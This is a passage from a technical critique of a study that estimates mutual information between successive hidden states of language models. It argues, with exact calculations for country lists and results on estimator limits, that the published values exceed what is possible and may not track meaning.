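Physicists had compared texts with scrambled copies of themselves well before there were large language models. Montemurro and Zanette (2009), in *Towards the quantification of the semantic information encoded in written language*, divided a book into parts of equal length and calculated the mutual information between a word and the part in which it occurs. It is high when words bunch together, as "instinct" does in *The Origin of Species*, where nearly all of its 69 occurrences fall in two stretches of the book. It is low for a word like "for", which occurs at much the same rate throughout. They then subtracted the average value over all possible shuffles of the same words:

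ΔI = M(J, W) − ⟨M̂(J, W)⟩

Here W is the word, J is the part of the book, M is the mutual information in the real text and ⟨M̂⟩ is its average over the shuffled versions.

The subtraction is necessary because a shuffled book still has positive mutual information. Suppose a book has 64 parts and some word occurs in it only once. Anyone who sees that word can tell which part it is from, which is worth log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The same is true after any shuffle, so those 6 bits have nothing to do with what the author meant, and subtracting the shuffled value removes them.

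In 5,258 English books, Montemurro and Zanette found that ΔI was usually close to 0.2 bits per word at the part length that maximized it. That length was about 3,000 words for *The Origin of Species*. They supported the connection between ΔI and meaning with evidence that they could judge without the measure. Collections of short quotations had the shortest maximizing lengths, around 50 to 70 words, and long histories with a single subject had the longest. The words that contributed most to ΔI in *The Origin of Species* included "species", "varieties" and "hybrids", though "on" ranked first. They wrote that any reader would choose such words as representative of the book, but they didn't test this with readers.

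Chen and colleagues use shuffled text only for comparison and subtract the values of single tokens. Applying the older subtraction to their table gives 17.27 − 11.55 = 5.72 bits at the seventh token. This measures the contribution of word order more directly than the 7.24 bits of IE, because it excludes the 1.5 bits that remain when the words are in random order. The subtraction would also cancel any error that affects both estimates equally.

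The two measures capture different kinds of meaning, however. ΔI depends only on how many times each word occurs in each part, so shuffling the words within every part wouldn't change it, even though the sentences would no longer make sense. It reflects the subjects of a book over thousands of words, whereas the test on IE concerns the order of seven or eight tokens. Evidence that one measure tracks meaning is therefore little evidence that the other does.

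### A comma and a space

A measure of meaning should barely change when an edit preserves the meaning. Chen and colleagues tested two such edits separately on the country lists for GPT2-XL. In the first, they put a comma before the first country. The values barely changed up to the comma after the third country, but then rose from 28.44 to 37.85 bits at the fourth country and from 29.47 to 41.05 bits at the comma after it. The published row must count positions from the first country, because an opening comma that is the same in every prompt would have zero mutual information.

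In the second, the fourth country has a space before it, which makes it a different token for GPT-2. The value at that country fell from 28.44 to 22.44 bits, and the value at the comma after it fell from 29.47 to 5.19 bits. That is lower than the 9.37 bits at the comma after the second country, as if adding the last two countries had made the list less meaningful.

| Country lists | Item 4 | Final comma |
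|---|---|---|
| Basic format | 28.44 | 29.47 |
| Comma before the first country | 37.85 | 41.05 |
| Space before the fourth country | 22.44 | 5.19 |

Chen and colleagues present these results as evidence that IE is sensitive to semantics and as an explanation of why language models react to small changes in a prompt. Models sometimes react strongly to formatting, so IE may reflect a real difference in how GPT2-XL processes the lists. But that would make it a measure of processing rather than meaning, because an extra comma doesn't enrich the meaning of four country names. The comma adds 11.6 bits, about twice the difference between normal and shuffled sentences in the same model. Neither result has a margin of error, and a second run with the basic format might also have given a different value.

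### Text by people and by language models

In the last of these comparisons, Chen and colleagues sent questions from OpenHermes to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 (70B). They divided the answers into short sequences and estimated the values from the hidden states of GPT2-XL. At the last token, the value was 19.4 bits for human text, 36.2 for Sonnet, 36.6 for Llama 3, 39.2 for GPT-4 and 45.3 for Opus. When they used Gemma's hidden states instead, the value was 25.9 bits for human text and 40.6 for GPT-4's text. The values at the first token were much closer together. In GPT2-XL, they were 10.9 bits for human text and between 11.2 and 12.6 for the four models' text.

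Chen and colleagues find this intuitive, because language models choose probable tokens and so reduce entropy more. But choosing probable tokens could just as well lower IE. Text made of probable tokens has less entropy to begin with, as English has less than Shannon's random letters, and this leaves less information for two hidden states to share. Their explanation also has little to do with semantics. If higher IE means richer semantics, Opus's answers should be more than twice as meaningful as the human ones, but nobody read the answers to check this.

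The paper also doesn't identify who wrote the human text or state how many answers there were. Its reference list describes OpenHermes as synthetic data and OpenOrca as "GPT augmented". In Gemma, the human text's values at the first three tokens (9.5, 16.8 and 22.4 bits) are close to those reported elsewhere in the paper for ordinary OpenHermes sequences (9.59, 16.80 and 22.28). The match may be a coincidence, and there is no such match for GPT2-XL. But if the human text came from OpenHermes, the experiment compared two sets of machine-written text, and the gap would need a different explanation, such as a difference in subject or in how answers begin.

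### Inconsistencies in the published numbers

Chen and colleagues say GPT2-XL has 12 layers, but it has 48. The 12-layer GPT-2 is the smallest version, with roughly a tenth as many weights as GPT2-XL. Their layer-by-layer tables for GPT2-XL have 11 rows, which fits a comparison of successive outputs from 12 layers. Either some of the results come from the smallest model, which would undermine the comparison by size, or they cover only the first quarter of GPT2-XL. The test on shuffled sentences used layer 11, which is near the end of the smallest model but less than a quarter of the way through GPT2-XL.

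The values for human and machine-written text also begin well above zero, so they too appear to be macro mutual information, without the subtraction. Readers can correct the values for the country lists by subtracting 4.69 bits, but they can't correct those for the written answers because the paper doesn't give their single-token values. The same table has nine positions, although the sequences are supposed to be eight tokens long.

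Two tables are also inconsistent for longer lists. One gives the IE of GPT2-XL after each of seven demonstrations as 4.01, 8.34, 12.95, 26.81, 61.59, 82.49 and 71.52 bits, which is a rise of 34.78 bits at the fifth demonstration and a fall of 10.97 at the seventh. The other lists the changes in IE from one item to the next. In it, the largest rise for GPT2-XL at the fifth item is 8.21 bits, and IE still rises slightly in all three categories at the seventh. The tables can't both be right if they describe the same lists. Chen and colleagues use the first when they connect an unstable IE with wrong answers.

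The rise at the fourth country allows the same check, because it appears in both the table of changes and the table of values for each position. For GPT2-XL, it is 13.12 bits in both. For Gemma, it is 22.16 bits in one table and 28.81 in the other, and for OpenLlama it is 45.26 and 36.99. With causal attention, later words can't affect how the model processes the first four countries, so a longer list shouldn't change the result. The discrepancies of 6.65 and 8.27 bits are about as large as the IE of an ordinary sentence in GPT2-XL.

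## What mutual information must be in a deterministic model

We can calculate the exact mutual information for the country lists without training a critic, because a language model is deterministic and each data set contains finitely many prompts. Under these conditions, the value depends almost entirely on how varied the prompts are, and hardly at all on the network's weights or the meaning of the words.

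### A dispute about compression

Researchers established this during a dispute about the information bottleneck, an idea from 1999. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) surveys its history. The idea is that a good internal representation T of an input X has high mutual information with the right answer Y and low mutual information with X, because it discards whatever the answer doesn't need. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small classifier learned such a representation by itself during ordinary training. Their estimate of I(X; T) rose briefly and then fell for most of training, and they argued that this compression explains why neural networks do well on new data. Saxe and colleagues then trained the same network with a different activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies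 to its input. This network classified about as well, but the estimate of I(X; T) didn't fall.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the exact mutual information could not have changed during training. By definition, I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T). If different inputs always produce different values of T, then T identifies X, so H(X|T) is zero and the mutual information is H(X), whatever the weights are. With an activation function that always increases, such as the tanh function in the first experiment, this is true for all weights except a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. The classifier had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the exact value was 12 bits at every layer and every stage of training.

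Suppose a neuron computes tanh(x) for four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Its outputs are about −0.995, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.995, and they share 2 bits with the input. If training moves the first three outputs to within a millionth of each other, the mutual information is still 2 bits, because all four outputs still differ. For inputs that vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite, so it doesn't reflect such changes either.

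The estimates changed because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided each neuron's range into 30 bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller bins, the curves approached 12 bits. The earlier fall reflected clustering rather than a loss of information, since training had moved the outputs for inputs with the same label closer together.

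### Different prompts lead to different hidden states

A language model is more complicated than these classifiers. Normalisation rescales each hidden state and attention averages over many positions, so two prompts might conceivably end in the same hidden state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model starts with random weights and trains for any finite number of steps, then with probability 1 no two prompts up to its maximum length have the same hidden state at the last position after the final layer.

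The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, causal attention, and components that are all real-analytic. Real-analyticity is a strict form of smoothness that includes common activation functions such as GELU but excludes any with a sharp corner. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. Training must consist of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, but each step may use one example, a batch or the whole data set.

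The proof relies on the fact that smooth functions rarely coincide. Suppose a model had a single weight w, and two prompts produced the hidden states w² and 3w − 2. These are equal only if w is 1 or 2, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either. Similarly, in a model with billions of weights, the hidden states for any two prompts coincide either for every setting of the weights or only on a set of settings with zero volume.

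To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues need one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, they choose weights that pass the last token through unchanged. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head attend to the difference. They then show that a training step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set with none, so the probability that the two prompts coincide remains zero.

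The first half of this argument doesn't involve training. A model with random weights already gives every prompt its own hidden state, even though it can't continue a list of countries or do anything else useful. The theorem also shows that training preserves this property.

IE also uses the layers before the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that at each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same representation under all weights, or nearly all weights give every prompt a different representation. Since one attention head is enough to separate two prompts, the second case should hold from the output of the first layer onwards. Von Strauss also argues that this property survives training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, if the arithmetic is exact. His proof does not cover training that clips large updates or rounds the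 weights. Developers often do both, so finished models are worth testing as well.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran such tests on 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and other text. They compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states in each layer and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 after the last layer. Next, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended each token in the vocabulary to them, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, again without a collision. The tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but the researchers searched where collisions seemed most likely.

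Rounding is the most obvious way the result could fail in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision. If rounding moves each hidden state by less than half the smallest distance between any two, none of them can merge. Von Strauss found no identical hidden states in Llama-3 and Qwen models running at 16-bit precision, and none after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels for each number, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even that many pairs among 100,000 equally likely prompts, which have 16.6 bits of entropy, would reduce the mutual information by at most about 0.03 bits, according to a calculation made for this report. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, to 4 or 8 bits, and found no collisions.

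They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It goes through the text from left to right and, at each position, tries tokens until one reproduces the hidden state there. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the hidden states fully preserved even meaningless text.

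### The exact value for a list of countries

These results determine the macro term of IE. The following derivation isn't in any of the papers, but it takes only two steps. Let X₁, …, X_T be the tokens up to and including some position. After the first layer, the hidden state M(l) that enters a layer identifies this whole prefix, and so does the hidden state M(l+1) that leaves it. Each therefore has the same entropy as the prefix, and no uncertainty about one remains once we know the other:

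I(M(l); M(l+1)) = H(M(l)) − H(M(l) | M(l+1)) = H(X₁, …, X_T) − 0

By the chain rule, the entropy of the prefix never falls as the text gets longer, so the exact macro mutual information never falls either. The mutual information rises if the earlier tokens leave any uncertainty about the next token, and stays the same if they determine it.

Unlike later layers, the first layer receives a state that contains only the current token and its position, because attention hasn't yet brought in anything else. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the final colon enters the first layer with the same hidden state as a colon in that position of any other prompt. The exact mutual information for this layer is therefore H(X_T), the entropy of the last token alone, which is zero when that token is a comma in every prompt.

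The country data set contains every ordered list of four different countries exactly once, so we can calculate its entropies without sampling error. The total entropy after four countries is log₂ 25 + log₂ 24 + log₂ 23 + log₂ 22, or 18.21 bits.

| Position | Different prefixes | Exact value in the first layer (bits) | Exact value in later layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 25 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
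| Comma | 25 | 0 | 4.64 |
| Country 2 | 600 | 4.64 | 9.23 |
| Comma | 600 | 0 | 9.23 |
| Country 3 | 13,800 | 4.64 | 13.75 |
| Comma | 13,800 | 0 | 13.75 |
| Country 4 | 303,600 | 4.64 | 18.21 |
| Comma | 303,600 | 0 | 18.21 |

The last column has the step pattern that Chen and colleagues found, with a rise at each country and none at the commas. Their estimates are higher than the exact values, by about 10 bits at the fourth country. Their results also appear to leave out the first layer. In the lowest layer they list for the animal data, the first comma has 2.83 bits, the same as the animal before it, but in the first layer it would have 0 bits.

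Subtracting the 4.64 bits of a single country gives an exact IE of 0, 4.58, 9.11 and 13.57 bits after one, two, three and four countries. We calculated these values from the number of possible lists alone. To check them for a particular model, one can run all 303,600 lists through it and count the distinct hidden states, without using a critic.

Adding a comma before the first country, or a space before the fourth, doesn't change the number of possible lists, so the exact mutual information stays at 18.21 bits. It is also the same in all four models. The large differences that Chen and colleagues report between formats and between models therefore can't be differences in exact mutual information. Reducing the pool from 25 countries to 15 lowers the exact value at the fourth country by only 3.2 bits, from 18.21 to 15.00, while their estimate fell by 11.3 bits.

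The exact value also does not level off at the seventh demonstration. The fifth, sixth and seventh countries add 4.39, 4.32 and 4.25 bits, and the total keeps rising until only one country is left, when it reaches 83.7 bits, so the saturation in the published estimates must have some other cause.

For ordinary sentences, the entropy of the prefix grows with the number of different beginnings, which gives a smooth curve. If we treat the 300,000 sequences in the sample as the whole population, this entropy can't exceed log₂ 300,000, or 18.19 bits. The estimates for GPT2-XL on OpenOrca level off close to this limit, at 17.88 bits, but the estimates for Gemma exceed it, reaching 22.41 bits.

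### Untrained networks, unrelated words and random answers

The derivation implies that the step pattern should remain when we remove the meaning, at least for the exact values. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights has never seen any text, so it can't connect France with Mexico or treat either as a country. The theorem still applies to it, and its exact values after one to four countries are the same 4.64, 9.23, 13.75 and 18.21 bits.

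The same is true of a trained model if we replace the countries with 25 unrelated tokens, such as "seven", "of" and "purple", and list four different ones at a time. Allowing repetitions would raise the final value slightly, to 18.58 bits, even though repeating a country, as in "Egypt, Egypt, Egypt, Egypt,", doesn't make a list richer.

A third prediction is more directly about in-context learning. Prompts like "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" can be built from 16 words with 16 different opposites. If each word is a single token and no word appears twice in a prompt, there are 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 such prompts, so the exact macro mutual information at the final colon is 11.71 bits. The opposites add nothing to it, because each one is determined by the word before its colon.

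If the two answers are instead drawn independently at random from the 16 opposites, each answer is uncertain and adds 4 bits, for a total of 19.71. Each token taken alone has the same entropy as before, so the micro terms are unchanged and exact IE also rises by 8 bits. Exact IE is therefore higher for demonstrations with random answers, which don't teach the task, than for those with correct answers.

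A demonstration helps a model when it reveals a regularity, and a regularity makes later tokens more predictable from earlier ones. Predictable tokens add little entropy, so the regularities a model learns from its context tend to reduce the total mutual information. Any explanation of in-context learning based on exact mutual information has to overcome this problem.

The critic's estimates could still behave differently from the exact values. Repeating the experiments on an untrained network would help check this, but Chen and colleagues report no such control. The collision tests by Nikolaou and colleagues used trained models, and von Strauss leaves a systematic comparison with untrained models to future work.

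The closest evidence comes from a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch. Throughout training, he measured how far the most crowded hidden states in the last layer were from their nearest neighbours, relative to the average length of a hidden state. This distance was about 0.2 and stayed within roughly 0.04 of its initial value. The separation between hidden states therefore came from the architecture and the random starting weights rather than from learning English. But he didn't estimate mutual information, so we can't tell from his results what IE would have been at the start.

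The missing experiment would take only about 59 hours on one graphics card. It would need 88 estimates of 40 minutes each, one for every combination of the eight positions in the country list and the 11 pairs of successive layers in a 12-layer model.

### Information that is easy to extract

A defender of IE can accept all of this and reply that exact mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. It counts a difference in the tenth decimal place as much as a large one, although later layers may be unable to use the small one. A critic is also a limited network, so its estimate may mainly reflect information that is easy to extract, often called usable information. The amount of usable information could depend on training, and perhaps on meaning, even where exact mutual information can't.

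The history of the information bottleneck gives this reply some support. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to the output of every neuron so that the mutual information would reflect what a network has learned. With the noise added, only distinctions larger than the noise contribute to the mutual information. In a classifier of handwritten digits, low levels of noise barely changed the number of errors, which was about 50 either way.

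In the earlier example with four inputs, suppose the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 move so close together that the gaps between them are much smaller than the noise, while the output for 3 stays far away. An observer can then tell only two groups apart, with probabilities ¾ and ¼, and the mutual information falls from 2 bits to about 0.81 bits. Unlike the exact value, this one depends on the distances between outputs, which training changes.

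How much text can be recovered from hidden states also depends on the extraction method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token texts from the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2. Their algorithm searches for a vector that reproduces each hidden state, then tests the tokens nearest to that vector. It recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly when limited to 1,000 search steps per token and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% when the limits were raised to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The hidden states contained the whole text in both cases, so the improvement came from the larger search.

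Both this algorithm and the one by Nikolaou and colleagues use the hidden states at every position. IE uses only the last position. The hidden state there also identifies the whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. Most of the exact information at the last position may therefore be difficult to extract, so estimates of it could vary widely.

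The shuffled sentences are the strongest evidence for the reply. Shuffling shouldn't lower the exact value, yet the estimate was 5.72 bits lower at the seventh token. If that result holds up, the critic detected a difference that doesn't affect exact mutual information.

A similar difference appears between layers in the animal lists. At the comma after the fourth animal, the exact value is 15.41 bits in both of the lowest two layers that Chen and colleagues list, but the estimate is 11.53 in the lower layer and 16.79 in the higher. Perhaps information about earlier animals has only just reached the comma in the lower layer, and the critic can't decode it well yet. Estimation error could also produce such a gap.

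The reply departs from the theory behind IE, which is about entropy. Chen and colleagues interpret a higher IE as a greater reduction of uncertainty. If IE instead measures how easily the critic can match one hidden state with the next, a different critic might rank the same texts differently, and anyone claiming that richer semantics raises IE would have to specify the critic.

Ease of extraction isn't the same as meaning either. In the reconstructions by Słowikowski and Majewski, the algorithm recovered content words almost perfectly and failed most often on common function words. They attribute the failures to the vectors for these function words lying close to those of many other tokens, which would explain the pattern without a link to meaning.

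The reply also does little to defend the evidence from the step pattern. Even if the critic is sensitive to meaning, the number of possible lists is enough to produce a rise at each country and none at the commas. An untrained network would again be a useful comparison for the shuffled sentences. It has learned neither grammar nor word meanings, so if shuffling also lowered its estimates, the cause would have to be the token statistics or the critic. If shuffling lowered the estimates only in the trained network, the defender of IE would have good evidence that the estimate responds to something the model has learned about language.

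## Whether the mutual information estimates can be trusted

For the first country in a list, the published estimates agree closely with the exact mutual information. By the fourth country, the estimates for every model exceed the entropy of the lists, which is an upper limit on mutual information. The likely cause is that the critic, the small network that scores pairs of hidden states, learns from a single fixed set of shuffled pairs. The estimates for shuffled sentences don't exceed this limit, but they may still reflect how easily a network can match one hidden state with the next, rather than mutual information.

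### Estimates above the entropy

The table compares estimates by Chen and colleagues with the exact values for the layers after the first, all in bits. The last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the expected number of shuffled pairs that join two lists with the same countries up to that position.

| Position | Exact value | GPT2-XL | Gemma | OpenLlama | Shuffled pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
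| Country 1 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 12,144 |
| Country 2 | 9.23 | 9.46 | 9.44 | 9.47 | 506 |
| Country 3 | 13.75 | 15.32 | 15.27 | 15.29 | 22 |
| Country 4 | 18.21 | 28.44 | 44.08 | 52.28 | 0 |
| Final comma | 18.21 | 29.47 | 36.37 | 85.61 | 0 |

The mutual information estimate for GPT2-XL is too high by 0.05 bits after one country, 0.23 after two, 1.57 after three and 10.23 after four. The estimate for OpenLlama at the final comma is 85.61 bits, enough to tell apart about 6 × 10²⁵ lists, but the data set has only 303,600.

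A mistake about units can't explain this. If the published numbers were in nats, they would be even further above the limit, because 18.21 bits is only 12.62 nats. Treating the hidden states as continuous doesn't help either. Song and Ermon point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) that the value of mutual information depends on whether one assumes discrete or continuous variables. With continuous inputs, the exact value in a deterministic network would be infinite at every position, so every estimate would be infinitely too low and the differences between models would mean nothing.

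The units are still uncertain. They are easiest to check at the first word, where the critic has only a few states to distinguish. For 25 countries, the exact value is 4.64 bits or 3.22 nats, and the published 4.69 fits bits. For 16 animals, it is 4 bits or 2.77 nats, and the published 2.83 fits nats. The 15 colours and the reduced pool of 15 countries should both give 3.91 bits or 2.71 nats, but the published values are 3.60 and 3.26, respectively. Oddly, 3.26 is close to the value in nats for all 25 countries.

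The animal values can't all be in nats, because the second and third animals add 4.06 and 4.20 to the estimate, while the exact increases are 2.71 and 2.64 nats, or 3.91 and 3.81 bits. The categories differ from the first word onwards, which Chen and colleagues suggest is due to the models' training data. But the exact values depend only on the number of words in each pool, so pool size and an inconsistent unit could account for much of the difference.

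### How the critic can overshoot

MINE takes the critic's average score for true pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average exponential score for pairs from separate draws. Suppose a critic gives a score of c to two hidden states from the same country list and 0 to any other pair. Two separate draws from the 303,600 lists give the same list once in 303,600 times. In base 2, the expression is therefore

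c − log₂(1 + (2ᶜ − 1)/303,600)

This equals about 10 bits at c = 10, 17.2 at c = 18.2 and 18.2 at c = 30. However large c is, it never exceeds the exact value of 18.21, because of the rare matches among the separate draws.

Instead of using separate draws, Chen and colleagues' algorithm shuffles the second hidden states once, before training begins, and their formula excludes pairs from the same text. For complete country lists, this means no shuffled pair matches. The average exponential score is then 1 whatever c is, so the expression reduces to c. The estimate would be 30 bits for a critic with c = 30 and 85.61 bits for one with c = 85.61.

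*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) describes the same weakness. On a finite sample, the formula gives its highest value when the critic gives every true pair its maximum score and every other pair a score of zero. The estimate therefore has no upper limit if the critic's scores are unbounded.

This would explain why the estimates are better for short lists. After one country, about 12,144 of the shuffled pairs join two lists that begin with the same country, so a critic that scores matches too highly also raises the term subtracted from the estimate. About 506 pairs still match after two countries, about 22 after three, and none after four, when the errors jump to more than 9 bits. The pattern appears in all four models, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause, since an error in the code could also produce impossible values.

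Once the matches are gone, only the training schedule limits the scores. Chen and colleagues gradually shrink the critic's updates almost to zero, so the estimate would depend on how far the scores had risen when training stopped. That could explain why the four models agree to within a quarter of a bit for three countries but range from 27.59 to 52.28 bits at the fourth. It could also explain why an extra comma adds almost 10 bits.

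### What held-out pairs would change

The usual way to check whether the critic has memorised pairs is to train it on one set of texts and score it on another. This would show how much of each estimate comes from memorisation.

But testing the critic on held-out texts wouldn't remove the whole problem. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so the states before and after a layer may be similar. A critic could learn to give c to any two similar states, and this rule would work on new texts too. If a researcher held out 60,000 country lists and shuffled them as before, no shuffled pair would match in that set either, so a critic that applied the rule perfectly would again give an estimate of c.

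A researcher could fix this by scoring every first state against every second state, including its true partner. Song and Ermon describe an estimator of this type, called contrastive predictive coding. Its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of texts compared, so it can be far too low but never absurdly high. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because comparing 300,000 texts with one another requires 90 billion scores. For the country lists, a researcher could make a correction with less computation by calculating how often separate draws should match and putting that frequency into the formula.

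An even simpler control is to break the pairing before training, so that the "true" pairs also combine states from different texts. The two states are then independent, or very nearly so, and the estimate should be about zero. If the critic's estimate is still many bits, it is separating two arbitrary lists of pairs. At 40 minutes per estimate, this control would be quick to run, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

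### What a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit that applies to every method, not only to MINE. Suppose a method turns N sampled pairs into a number and promises that, for any distribution at all, this number will be no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. They show that, with 50 or more samples, the number will then be at most

2 ln N + 5

nats at least 96% of the time, whatever the distribution. For N = 300,000, ln N is 12.6 nats or 18.2 bits, and the whole bound is 30.2 nats or 43.6 bits.

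The proof is a version of the birthday paradox. A collection of 6 trillion different, equally likely texts has an entropy of about 42 bits, and a random sample of 300,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing any text twice. A collection a trillion times larger has an entropy of about 82 bits, and a sample of the same size will almost certainly contain no repeats either. Without assumptions about the texts, repeats are the only evidence of a collection's size, so the two samples look the same. A method that guaranteed an entropy of at least 60 bits for the larger collection would give the same guarantee for the smaller one and be wrong. Since mutual information can't exceed entropy, the limit applies to estimates of both.

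The same paper gives a tighter limit of ln N, or 18.2 bits, for someone who knows the distribution of true pairs exactly but has only samples of pairs from separate draws. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, restate this limit for the case where both kinds of pairs are sampled, and conclude that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. So each additional bit a researcher wants to guarantee doubles the number of texts required.

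These results limit what a method can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be right. For example, the estimate of 45.3 bits for text by Claude 3 Opus is above 43.6, so even 300,000 sequences couldn't guarantee it, but it might be correct, since nobody knows the entropy of that text. The estimate of 28.44 bits for GPT2-XL is below 43.6, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but the exact entropy of the country lists does.

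Chen and colleagues state that more than 300,000 samples are enough for a good estimate. A theorem in the original MINE paper seemed to support this, because the number of samples it required grew only moderately. McAllester and Stratos found that its proof mistakenly applies a standard inequality to the critic's score instead of to the exponential of the score. After the correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the size of the scores the critic can give.

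Song and Ermon show that even an ideal critic would give unstable results. Its exponential score is the ratio between the probability of a pair as a true pair and its probability under separate draws. Over separate draws, this ratio averages exactly 1. In a sample of n draws, the variance of the average is at least

(e^I − 1)/n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. For the country lists, with n = 303,600, the standard deviation is at least 0.009 after one country, 0.04 after two, 0.2 after three and 1.0 after four. By the fourth country, in other words, the error is typically as large as the quantity itself.

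The standard deviations that Chen and colleagues report for GPT2-XL also grow with the length of the list, from less than 0.01 at the first demonstration to 2.61 at the fourth and 7.22 at the sixth. They don't explain what the deviations are calculated over. They suspect that the growth is related to the model's wrong answers, but an estimator of this kind would become less stable as the lists grew more varied, even if the model answered every prompt correctly.

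### Tests with known answers

Because nobody knows the true mutual information for most real data, researchers usually test estimators on artificial data. McAllester and Stratos generated pairs of vectors with 128 normally distributed numbers each, for which a simple formula gives the exact value. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps, using 128 new pairs per step, and chose the settings whose estimates came closest to that value. All values are in nats.

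| True value | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

MINE's estimates were too low every time, whereas in the country lists they were too high. This is probably because the critic received new pairs at every step and had no fixed set to memorise. The estimates were also highly unstable from step to step. Since the direction of MINE's error can depend on the training procedure, readers can't infer whether a published value is likely to be too high or too low just from knowing that MINE was used.

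The more accurate method, in the last column, fits one model that predicts X alone and another that predicts X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average log loss from the first's. It remained accurate when McAllester and Stratos gave it the wrong type of distribution. On held-out text, it estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences with their German translations. The estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound, but its error was small for unrelated texts. For shuffled pairs of either kind, it was between −2 and −3 bits, where the right answer is 0.

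Song and Ermon proposed three tests of an estimator that don't require knowing the true mutual information. The estimator should give zero for independent variables. Processing the data shouldn't raise its estimate. For two independent pairs of the same kind, it should give twice the value it gives for one pair. None of the estimators they tried passed all three tests on images. Those that score pairs, like MINE, failed the third test when the mutual information was high. The country estimates also fail when it is high.

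Song and Ermon tried to stabilise MINE by capping the scores in the term it subtracts. *DEMI* (2020) repeated such tests on images of handwritten digits, and most methods did well on the first two measurements. The exception was Song and Ermon's estimator without the cap, which has the same formula as MINE and gave widely varying results.

Vectors of normally distributed numbers are very different from hidden states, so success on them may not carry over to language models. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, built tests from real images and texts instead. They pair items of the same class and control the true mutual information with a binary symmetric channel, which flips a bit with a set probability. For example, if film reviews fall into two equally common classes and each review makes its class clear,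 two reviews drawn separately from the same randomly chosen class share 1 bit. If the second review comes from the other class 10% of the time, they share 0.53 bits.

The country lists are also a test of this kind, although Chen and colleagues didn't design them as one. They are text, their exact mutual information is known, and they use the same hidden states and critic as the rest of the study. The critic's estimate is accurate for one country, nearly accurate for two, and far off for four. Most texts made of ordinary sentences differ from all the others after a few tokens, so their later positions have as few matches as the four-country lists.

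### Usable information

The estimates may still reflect usable information, the information that a limited network can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this idea precise. A researcher first names a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor gives probabilities for Y, either after seeing X or without seeing anything. The usable information from X to Y is

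I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. V must also allow a predictor to ignore X, so that having X never makes the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is two fair binary digits and Y is their parity. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a predictor that can only turn a fixed weighted sum of the digits into a probability can't do better than guessing, so the usable information for predictors of that type is 0. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, where a representation contains a lot of information in a form too nonlinear for a given predictor. If an earlier layer of a network computes the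 parity and stores it as a third digit, the same predictor can read it directly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Processing can therefore increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages contain the enemy's plans whether or not anyone can read them, but decoding them makes the plans much easier to predict. Usable information also depends on direction, because Y may be easy to compute from X even when X is very hard to recover from Y.

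Usable information is also easier to estimate, as long as V isn't too complex. Xu and colleagues bound the error by the sum of a term for the complexity of V and a term inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 300,000 samples, and predictors whose log-probabilities stay within 10 nats of zero, the second term is only about 0.11 nats at 98% confidence. This guarantee is possible because the researcher specifies in advance which predictors V contains.

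### Another reading of the shuffled sentences

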